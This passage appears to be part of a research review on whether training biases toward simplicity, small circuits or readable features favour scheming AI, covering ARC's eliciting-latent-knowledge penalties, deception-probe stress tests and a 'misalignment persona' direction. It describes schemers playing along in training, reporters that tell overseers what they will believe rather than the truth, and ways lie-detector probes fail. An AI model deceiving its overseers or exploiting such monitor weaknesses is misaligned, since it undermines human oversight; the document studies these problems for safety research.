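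Training is also different from drawing weights at random. An earlier version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that the two are similar in one respect. Gradient descent finds a given function about as often as random draws do, if you count only the draws that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also trained networks on small sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Drawing the random weights from a wider distribution again led to more errors. For the digits, it also produced more complex random functions, but they estimated complexity there by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. That measures how abruptly the output changes, which isn't the same as the length of a program.

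Even the experiments with 7 bits can't show whether training favours short descriptions or small circuits. A function of 7 bits has only 128 answers, so none takes much computation, and a function with a short description can't need a large circuit.

### Why a short description can take up more parameter space

The usual explanation for a bias towards short descriptions is that they leave more parameters free. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, starts with programs. Suppose we run a random string of 1,000 bits as a program. If a function needs only the first 100 bits, the other 900 can have any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings compute it. About a thousandth as many strings compute a function that needs 110 bits. Similarly, if a network needs exact values for only a few of its parameters, many settings of the rest give the same function.

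Bushnaq uses this idea to limit the errors of a learner that starts by treating all parameter settings as equally likely and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. Let *w*\* be any setting that predicts the data well, and let C be the cost in bits of locating its behaviour in parameter space:

C(*w*\*, ε) = −log₂(share of parameter space that matches the predictions of *w*\* within ε on every input)

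After *N* predictions, the learner's total log loss satisfies

total loss ≤ C(*w*\*, ε) + *N*ε + (total loss of *w*\*)

For example, if the matching settings fill a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.0001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than *w*\* over a million predictions.

The bound holds even if the inputs change after training, which matters for schemers because they behave differently when their situation changes. But it limits only the total error. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.1% adds about 10 bits of error, so a bound of 1,100 bits allows 110 such mistakes. Also, the bound is for an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent.

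Turning this into a claim about short programs requires connecting C with program length. Bushnaq thinks behaviour that takes up a lot of a network's parameter space probably also has a fairly short program, because a program can simulate the network. He thinks the converse, that behaviour with a short program takes up a lot of the parameter space, is false in general, because his definition of a network covers families of polynomials, which can't run arbitrary programs. The converse might hold for transformers that reason in text, but he hasn't managed to prove it because the unused parameters tend to interfere with the computation. The simplicity argument depends on the converse, since its premise is that a schemer has a short description and its conclusion is that training is likely to produce a schemer.

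### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory studies models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. It measures their complexity by how quickly the region of acceptable settings around a good solution shrinks as the limit on loss is tightened. If a setting is acceptable when its average excess loss is below ε, the acceptable share of parameter space is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the learning coefficient. Specifying an acceptable setting therefore takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved.

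For example, suppose a model has one parameter *w* and its excess loss is *w*². A loss below 0.0001 requires *w* to be within 0.01 of zero, and a loss below 0.000001 requires it to be within 0.001. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the range 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range narrows only by a factor of about 3.2, so λ is 1/4. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity for the region around one trained model.

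C requires two parameter settings to agree on every input, whereas the learning coefficient depends on the average loss over the training distribution. Suppose a small change to an aligned model's parameters leaves its behaviour in training the same but makes it misbehave elsewhere. The changed setting still counts towards the region that determines the learning coefficient, but not towards C.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the coefficient to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that a code that first describes a model and then *n* data points can have an overhead of about λ log *n*. Doubling the data therefore adds about λ bits to the overhead. They also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each weight less precisely, until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with larger estimated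 coefficients were generally harder to compress. When the compression method was reduced precision, this relationship was linear over much of training.

These results support using the coefficient to measure the complexity of whole language models. However, Urdshals and colleagues say explicitly that "simple" here means simple by the model's own implicit bias. Kolmogorov complexity is a different quantity, and the two can rank functions in opposite orders. Consider an artificial model with one parameter θ:

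*f*(*x*) = (1 − θ³) *p*(*x*)

Here *p* is a polynomial with long, arbitrary coefficients. The output is always 0 when θ is 1, which has a very short description, and is *p* when θ is 0, which has a long one. But θ³ barely changes near θ = 0, so many more settings of θ give almost exactly *p* than give almost exactly 0. If the loss is the squared error, λ is 1/6 for *p* and 1/2 for the zero function. If the outputs of *p* are about 1 in size and the tolerated loss is one in a million, the region for *p* is about 300 times as wide as the region for the zero function.

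Real networks are less contrived, and researchers on both sides of this debate expect the two quantities to correlate in practice. But that correlation depends on how an architecture maps parameters to functions, and singular learning theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Small weights and short programs

Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects this practice to program length. The proof covers transformers that apply the same block in a loop, with weights that are multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, it shows that

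smallest possible sum of |weight / δ|^*p* ~ K / log₂ K

The exponent *p* is at least 1, and "~" means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so the sum is at least the number of nonzero weights.

The proof works in both directions. A program can simulate the network from a list of its nonzero weights. Locating each weight takes about log₂ K bits, which is why the logarithm appears. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of its zero and nonzero weights, then read the program out and run it using the network's loop.

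Among looped networks that compute a given function, the one with the smallest weights is therefore close to a compressed program. Musat stresses that this describes the best possible network, not the one that training reaches. Drawing weights at random doesn't reach it either. In very wide looped networks with independent random weights, either small norms almost never occur or almost none of the networks ever output anything. So the findings about random networks without loops don't automatically carry over to looped ones.

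The approximation is also too coarse to compare goals. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 to store the program. Even at a trillion bits, the construction uses about twice as many as the formula gives. Carlsmith's lower estimate of a schemer's advantage was 50 bits, which is too small to detect with errors of this size.

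### Jacot's theorem on circuit size

In a network without loops, every step needs its own weights, so a short program may still need a large network. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that training such a network is more like looking for a small circuit than for a short program. He notes that no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit directly does much better than brute force. His theorem connects circuit size to a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights.

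The theorem concerns functions of real numbers, which a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate. Let C(*f*, ε) be the smallest number of gates that approximates *f* with an error of at most ε. Jacot classifies functions by how fast this number grows:

C(*f*, ε) ≤ *c* ε^(−γ)

If γ is 3, halving the error can take 8 times as many gates. Jacot focuses on functions with γ above 2, which he calls "harder than Monte Carlo". Monte Carlo methods estimate an average by random sampling, and halving their error takes 4 times as many samples. For functions with γ above 2, a weighted average of several functions needs a circuit not much larger than those for the functions themselves. This makes the problem convex, up to a constant factor, and convex problems are usually much easier to optimise. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how their error falls with more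 data.

The other side of the theorem concerns residual networks (ResNets). Jacot gives each network a score that adds up the sizes of its weights, multiplying each by how strongly it affects the output. In a simplified version, the score is

R(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| × (average size of ∂*f*/∂θᵢ)

A network with a low score R is easy to prune. You can remove all but about R²/ε² of its connections, ignoring constants and logarithms, and change the output by at most ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the network was. The ResNet norm of a function measures how large a score networks need to approximate it more and more closely. The proofs use a stricter version of the score.

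Leaving out small corrections, the main result is a bound on both sides:

circuit norm at rate 2ω ≲ ResNet norm at rate ω ≲ circuit norm at rate ω

A circuit norm measures how many gates a function needs if the number grows at the given rate. Jacot proves the left side by pruning a ResNet into a circuit and the right side by building a ResNet from circuits. Both sides also include a term for how abruptly the function changes, so the ResNet norm measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

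Turning a circuit with ε^(−ω) gates into a ResNet and back can produce a circuit with ε^(−2ω) gates. Finding the lowest-norm network therefore guarantees only that its circuit has at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates, up to constants. If 1,000 gates were enough, the guarantee would allow a million. Jacot suspects that the gap between ω and 2ω matters only for functions with very irregular intermediate steps. For a chain of smooth functions that each have 12 inputs and two derivatives, the exponent is at most 7.5, compared with a best possible value of 6.

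The right side of the bound also counts deep circuits as larger than wide ones with the same number of gates. For example, 1,000 gates count as about 3,200 when split into 10 equal layers and as 10,000 when split into 100. A real preference for shallow circuits would support the speed argument against schemers, but Jacot thinks this depth penalty probably comes from his method of proof.

He hasn't proved that gradient descent minimises the ResNet norm. He expects the main difficulty to be showing that it escapes saddle points, where the loss is flat but lower values are nearby. His early investigations suggest that each escape roughly corresponds to learning another part of the circuit. He notes that learning a chain of steps seems to require intermediate results that are correlated with the final answer.

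Parity shows why that condition matters. In the tree of XOR gates, the output of every gate before the last is uncorrelated with the answer, and Shoshani and Shamir prove that gradient descent can't learn parity in any reasonable time. Gradient descent can therefore fail to learn a function that has both a short program and a small circuit.

### Where circuit size and program length part

According to Jacot, the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program mainly when the program's running time is much greater than its length. For example, a short program can compute the parity of a million bits, but the corresponding circuit has 999,999 XOR gates.

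Hubinger's schemer has a similar structure, because it has a shorter description but needs extra reasoning. That reasoning takes extra gates, so if training favours small circuits, the preference for simplicity that was supposed to help the schemer would partly count against it. Reasoning in text weakens this effect, because the model can use the same weights for every token.

### Features that are easy to read from the input

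In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues studied which of two features a network uses when both help it predict the correct label. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

In their main experiments, each input was a list of 100 numbers that contained two features. The "core" feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was usually less reliable, but the researchers scaled it up so that it made up more of the input. They compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut was large enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the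 shortcut. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce it.

The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour gave evidence about the label. A ResNet relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks, that the bias is absent without nonlinear units and present with ReLUs.

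Availability is related to readout complexity, but they aren't the same. Multiplying a feature by 64 can change which feature the network uses. But it doesn't make the feature any easier for an unrestricted linear probe to read, because the probe can use a weight 64 times smaller. It also barely changes the length of the program or the size of the circuit.

The closest link to readout comes from earlier work that Hermann and colleagues cite. It found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually came to represent the one that a linear decoder could read better before training. A probe on the trained network doesn't measure this initial readability, because training can make a feature easy to read after the network has started to rely on it. The experiments on representation bias also showed that features a network uses equally can end up represented with very different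 strengths.

Measuring availability separately from predictivity is difficult. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. When the data contained several shortcuts, the measure could also fail to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

### Cases where the three preferences disagree

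Suppose two rules fit all the training data but give different answers on other inputs. The table shows which rule each preference would favour. The weighted vote multiplies each of 64 bits by an arbitrary 16-bit number, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold.

| Two rules that fit | Shorter description | Smaller circuit | Easier for logistic regression to read from the input |
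|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 64 bits, or a weighted vote | Parity: a few lines, against about 1,000 bits | Parity: 63 XOR gates, against thousands of gates for a standard adding circuit | Weighted vote |
| Parity of a million bits, or a random table on 10 of them | Parity | Random table: roughly a hundred gates | Almost a tie, since neither is readable |
| Two copied bits, one multiplied by 64 | Almost a tie | Almost a tie | Tie |

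In the first row, readability gives the right prediction, since even a linear model can learn a weighted vote. In the third row, none of the three explains why a network would prefer the larger feature. Grokking is evidence against readability, because a linear probe can't read the sum modulo 113 from the raw input, yet training eventually replaces the memorised answers with a compact algorithm.

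The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that training favours only one kind of simplicity. Early in training, what a network learns seems to depend heavily on which features give gradient descent a useful signal. If training continues after the network fits the data, pressure towards small weights can replace its solution with a more compact one. Which kind of simplicity matters may then depend on the length of training and the strength of weight decay.

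### Do these results apply to a language model's goals?

Most of the direct evidence comes from small networks or image classifiers, and none of the experiments measured a goal. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity, although they think simplicity is still important. The compression experiments on Pythia used language models, but they measured the complexity of everything each model had learned.

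The experiments on random networks also look at networks that haven't learned anything yet, whereas a language model probably develops lasting goals only after it has learned a great many concepts from text. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a notion of simplicity that suits this situation better. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it from everything the learner already has. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". A trained language model already has a world model, so for it this measure comes close to pointing cost.

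However, Ebtekar and colleagues propose this as an ideal standard for learning and offer only preliminary evidence that current AI systems approximate it. Their proposal therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning favours the goal with the shortest pointer.

The results on availability are also hard to apply to schemers because both features in those experiments helped to predict the label, so using either one directly improved performance. "What the developers want" and "what earns reward" are similarly connected to performance in training. A schemer's own goal helps to predict which action earns reward only through the reasoning that it should play along for now. If availability matters for goals as it does for image features, it should mostly favour motives that closely follow reward and are already easy to read when reinforcement learning begins. Those motives could still be the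 wrong ones, just as a network can rely on the larger shape when the smaller one predicts the label better.

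## Can a penalty on readout size or on computation select an honest readout?

If training doesn't reliably favour one kind of simplicity, developers could favour one themselves by penalising readouts that are large or slow. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether such a penalty could make a model report what it knows. They expect any solution to help with schemers too, because both problems require a penalty that favours an honest model over another that does equally well in training.

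### Two reporters with the same training score

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the beginning of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system carries out plans whose predicted recordings look good to people. But a plan that tampers with the camera could produce a recording that looks good while someone steals the diamond. The predictor probably represents the tampering somewhere, since it needs this information to predict what the camera will show.

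Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a predictor "knows". One of their informal criteria is that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the fact and so improves its predictions.

To extract this knowledge, they add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters do equally well on these cases:

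- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is in the room.
- The human simulator takes the predicted recording and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The two disagree when people can't detect the tampering. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it copies them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume perfect answers. Training then minimises

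loss on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since both reporters have the same loss, the one with the lower penalty wins.

They judge each penalty by its worst case, looking for any plausible predictor that would make it fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty gives no guarantee, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Penalising the reporter's complexity

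The first penalty is on the reporter's description length, for example through weight decay. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Training a reporter to answer a single question could widen the difference in length, because the simulator would still need most of its model of human reasoning.

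This fails if the predictor is very large. The human model stays the same size, but the translation can grow with no obvious limit. Suppose the predictor represents the world as physical fields, and the question is how many people are in a room. The translator then has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and eventually to people.

Christiano and colleagues make this more precise using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the imaginary humans see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. They argue that the description of how the objects behave, which the simulator needs, grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter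 when the objects are large enough.

The simulator could also need a shorter description than this comparison suggests. A predictor of the real world has to predict people, so the reporter may be able to reuse the predictor's model of them. As with a schemer's goal, what matters then is how much description each reporter needs beyond what the network already contains.

### Penalising the reporter's computation time

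The second penalty is on the time the reporter takes to answer. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer what situation best explains the whole recording, but the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred.

A larger predictor also makes translation slower, since the translator may have to combine a huge number of variables. But the simulator's work may grow too, because it has to draw the best conclusions it can from the human model, and the real world contains inference problems of almost unlimited difficulty. The translator could keep its advantage if it can reuse the predictor's answers to these problems.

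The penalty fails if the inference needed for the training questions is easy. The simulator then needs only a fixed amount of computation, while translation needs more than that if the predictor is large enough. Adding hard problems doesn't necessarily help, because they may be too hard for both reporters. For example, neither can determine what an encrypted message contains if the predictor couldn't decrypt it.

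Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the first, because someone might design training questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for a reporter that can reuse the predictor's work. They would even accept a reporter that uses translation as one step in a dishonest strategy, because researchers might then be able to extract that step.

### Charging for the computation behind the activations

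The human simulator needs the predicted recording, which is the last thing the predictor computes. The translator can often stop earlier. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft happens, while the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the camera will show the rip.

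The third penalty therefore charges the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads, as well as for its own. In a general form,

penalty = α × U + β × R

U is the amount of upstream computation, which the predictor does to produce those activations. R is the amount of readout computation, which the reporter does afterwards, and α and β are weights. Christiano and colleagues add the two amounts, so both weights are 1, and average the total over questions.

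Suppose a predictor needs 1,000 units of computation to predict a recording, but works out where the diamond is after 400. Because the predictor represents the world as atoms, a reporter that translates its answer needs 60 more units, while a reporter that simulates a person watching the recording needs only 20. Either reporter could also ignore the predictor's results and redo the work from the raw input.

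| Reporter | U | R | α = 0, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 20 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 400 | 60 | 60 | 460 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 20 | **20** | 1,020 | **1,400** | 1,000 |
| Translator that redoes the work | 0 | 460 | 460 | 460 | 9,200 | 0 |
| Simulator that redoes the work | 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 20,400 | 0 |

If the penalty counts only the readout, it favors the human simulator, so the smallest readout is not the honest one. If the penalty weights the predictor and the reporter equally, it favors the translator by a wide margin, and it makes no difference which of the two does the work. The pseudocode in the 2021 report relies on this when it gives the reporter only the predictor's inputs and random numbers and then penalizes computation time.

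The translator needs 40 more units of readout than the simulator but 600 fewer units upstream, so the simulator again has the lower penalty once β is more than 15 times α. If only upstream computation is penalized, both reporters that redo the work have a penalty of zero, so the penalty can't be used to distinguish honest from dishonest reporters.

Even with sensible weights, this penalty has a counterexample. A third reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that a person will believe it is. In training, people's beliefs are correct, so this reporter gives the right answers. But suppose a skilled robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The reporter can already show that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it answers "yes" even if the robber then steals it.

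In the example, suppose the shortcut lets the reporter stop after 300 units on average and takes 65 units of its own. With equal weights its penalty is 365, less than the translator's 460. If α is 1, the shortcut or a version that redoes the work has the lowest penalty until β reaches about 15.6, and the human simulator has the lowest after that. No choice of weights gives the translator alone the lowest penalty. If the shortcut took 70 units instead of 65, the translator would have the lowest penalty for β between 10 and 15. The outcome can therefore depend on small differences in penalty that nobody knows how to measure in a real network.

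Christiano and colleagues think penalties on computation become more promising when combined with checks across many inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar action makes tampering likely, and people notice only that the diamond now looks safe more often. The human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as competing explanations for this, so it reports one or the other but rarely both. The translator's reports of the two are independent if the events are. People could penalise a reporter for rarely reporting both, although a dishonest one might learn to disguise the pattern.

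### The prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals overcame the counterexamples published by then, but the Center found new counterexamples to them too.

Several proposals limited how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses them separately for each question, simulation still works, because predicting what a person will believe may require fewer activations than determining what is true. If developers fix the set in advance, it may omit activations that translation needs. For example, the predictor might store facts in an order that depends on when it detected each one. Other proposals gave each reporter a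 random subset, in the hope that some subsets would allow only translation. But if simulation needs far fewer activations, almost any subset large enough for translation will also be large enough for simulation.

Other proposals would compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, keeping only what is needed to answer questions. But the compressor could itself simulate a person and store that person's beliefs. This code would be shorter than any that allows translation, because it would leave out everything that people don't understand. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that computing such a code is feasible, and expected the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

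A third idea was to train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors and penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. Translation might be the simplest option for the first predictor, and each later translator would then need only a small update. This fails if a predictor develops a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world. The translator then needs a whole new part, and adding a human simulator for the second method may be a smaller change.

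### Later theory

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that correct feedback alone does not guarantee an honest agent. Suppose the evaluators, whether people or systems, are always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well may then produce one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will predict their verdicts.

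The theorem doesn't rule out the penalties, which are meant to remove this indifference. It also assumes that people and the AI describe the world using the same variables, so it doesn't address the difficulty of translation. The counterexample to penalising complexity depends on their using different variables.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, instead of penalising the reporter. It tells the model how good the oversight is, so that developers can later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center raised the concern that, under similar proposals, a model may learn which answers go with each level of oversight quality in the training data, and then behave badly when given a level that the data could never contain.

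The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from penalties on size and speed. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives ARC no longer pursues. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan to use these explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then train against bad predictions. He gives the most ambitious version about a 10% chance of success before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

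### Experiments with large and small readouts

Some current readouts are as large as the model they read. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations, including what secret word that model has learned to hint at but never say. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026), and it may be unable to put a concept into words even when the activations contain it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles also hallucinate and give vague answers. Oracles are hard to evaluate because, like other powerful probes, they may compute the answer themselves, in this case by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that text.

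The experiment closest to the third penalty used small readouts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The team trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on Bob's, where it often differs.

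Probes on middle layers usually continued to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the kind of examples it was trained on. If the best AUC was 0.90, a layer needed at least 0.88. This resembles penalizing the amount of computation before the readout while keeping the type of readout fixed.

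The hardest test used probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and applied to Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained and tested on Alice's prompts with the correct answers. It closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

These results are encouraging for early readouts, but Bob's errors follow simple rules that fine-tuning added to models that had already learned a lot. The models may have computed the true answer first and then altered it. A network that computes what people will believe before it computes what is true could produce the opposite result.

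The experiment also shows why readout size alone can't identify the honest probe. In the final layer, the truth was almost as easy to read from Bob's prompts as from Alice's (AUC 0.862 versus 0.867) when the researchers trained the probe on correct answers for those prompts. A probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the model's answer can therefore read the same layer with the same number of weights.

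## How could the cost of turning a concept into a goal be measured?

Adding a reporter or a probe to a model leaves the model itself unchanged. Pointing cost, by contrast, concerns a change to the model. If θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for a change to them, the pointing cost of a goal *g* is

cost(*g*) = min over changes Δ of {size(Δ) : the model with weights θ + Δ pursues *g*}

To measure this, researchers have to decide how to define the size of a change and how to tell that a model pursues a goal. Training a probe doesn't settle either question. The researcher supplies the labels and fits the probe's weights outside the network, so Δ is zero however accurate the probe is. Intervention tests change the model's behaviour, but the researcher makes the change by hand on each run, so the tests don't show what it would take to build that change into the weights.

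### What deception probes show

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published linear probes that estimate whether a model's answer is deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) retested three of these probes, along with others. Language models answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant.

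On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe trained on role-play scenarios scored an AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance). But each lie followed a prompt that set up the character and each true answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. With both answers placed after the character's prompt, the score fell to 0.819. A second Apollo probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. In another test, the correct answers broke a formatting instruction and the wrong ones followed it. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.4 on this test, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate truth from obedience, and it scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same prompt.

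*Rift* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history, but it may have been detecting the prompt template.

Even a perfect deception probe wouldn't measure how simple a schemer is to specify. The models in these tests lied because of a sentence in the prompt, and their weights were the same when they told the truth. Like a probe for what the developers want, a deception probe could work on both an honest model and a schemer, and its size wouldn't show which model takes more parameters to specify.

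A concept can also be readable in a model that can't act on it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. In Qwen2.5-32B, a direction in the activations, called a misalignment persona, carries much of this behaviour. A classifier could read the persona in the base model, before any instruction training, with an AUC of about 0.89. But pushing the base model's activations along this direction mostly made its text incoherent. Adding such a direction to a related model that could express it produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

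### The smallest update that changes behaviour

One way to measure the size of Δ is to limit how many numbers training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W of a trained model and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, A is *d* by *r* and B is *r* by *k*, where *r* is the rank. Training adjusts *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that is 8,000 numbers at rank 1 instead of 16 million. For the whole of Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports about 2.5 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

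Much smaller updates are possible. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method that generates fixed random combinations of the strongest directions in each weight matrix and trains only a short list of coefficients for them. All the matrices can share these coefficients. With reinforcement learning on school maths problems, 13 coefficients, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91%, and 120 raised it to 95%.

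Some of this gain may come from learning how to present answers, since the same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model under a different setup. But the method also worked on six harder maths benchmarks, where 13 coefficients produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training and 196 produced 87% of it.

The size of the update also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, it reached only 84% with 120 coefficients, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that imitation requires the model to learn every detail of a solution, whereas a reward indicates which details matter. A pointing cost measured with imitation could therefore be far too high for goals that arise through reinforcement learning.

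A related measure, intrinsic dimension, is the smallest number of random directions in parameter space that training needs to reach a chosen share of full performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar test that trains only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands. The number of parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal would therefore depend heavily on how reliably the model has to pursue that goal.

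Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, include the required level of performance in their definition. For a task T, a performance level δ and a model with weights θ,

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ on T

The program can contain adapter weights, compressed training examples or a compressed prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to solve 72.2% of the school maths problems. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without help.

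If the task is to act on a particular goal, this measure is close to pointing cost, except that a goal given in a prompt isn't stored in the weights. It also differs from what a probe measures. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared their programs with a method that trains only the model's output layer, which they consider closely related to probing. On the maths problems, that method gave neither short programs nor high accuracy.

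All these figures are upper limits, because nobody can rule out a shorter program or a smaller update. This is a problem for the simplicity argument, which compares how many bits two goals require. If researchers find a 300-bit update for one goal and a 350-bit update for another, they may have missed a smaller update for the second.

### The number of bits learned from examples

Another approach is to count the information that training takes from its data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* applies online coding to the whole model instead of a probe. The excess description length (EDL) is

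EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example *i* just before training on it) − *n* × (final model's average loss on new examples)

where *n* is the number of examples. Suppose a model sees 1,000 examples and its losses on first seeing them add up to 400 bits. If the trained model still loses 0.3 bits on each new example, the EDL is 400 − 300 = 100 bits. With random labels the expected EDL is zero, because nothing the model memorises helps it with new examples.

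The framework distinguishes eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. When training elicits an ability, each additional example adds less EDL than the last, but when it teaches one, the EDL per example can rise at first as the model combines the parts of the new skill. The paper previews experiments in which first teaching a model multiplication reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which measures EDL in practice, finds that a few bits in a single example can often give a model a large share of its best performance.

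Pointing at an existing concept should look like elicitation. Carlsmith's upper limit is 50 bits, which is enough to choose among 2⁵⁰ concepts. An ideal learner could identify the right one from 50 yes-or-no examples if each ruled out half of the remaining concepts, and the EDL would then be 50 bits.

Turning a concept into a goal could take more parameters than Carlsmith's estimate, which assumes one parameter per bit. Adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning when they have to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, or about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. At the elicitation rates, 50 bits would take 500 to 5,000 parameters.

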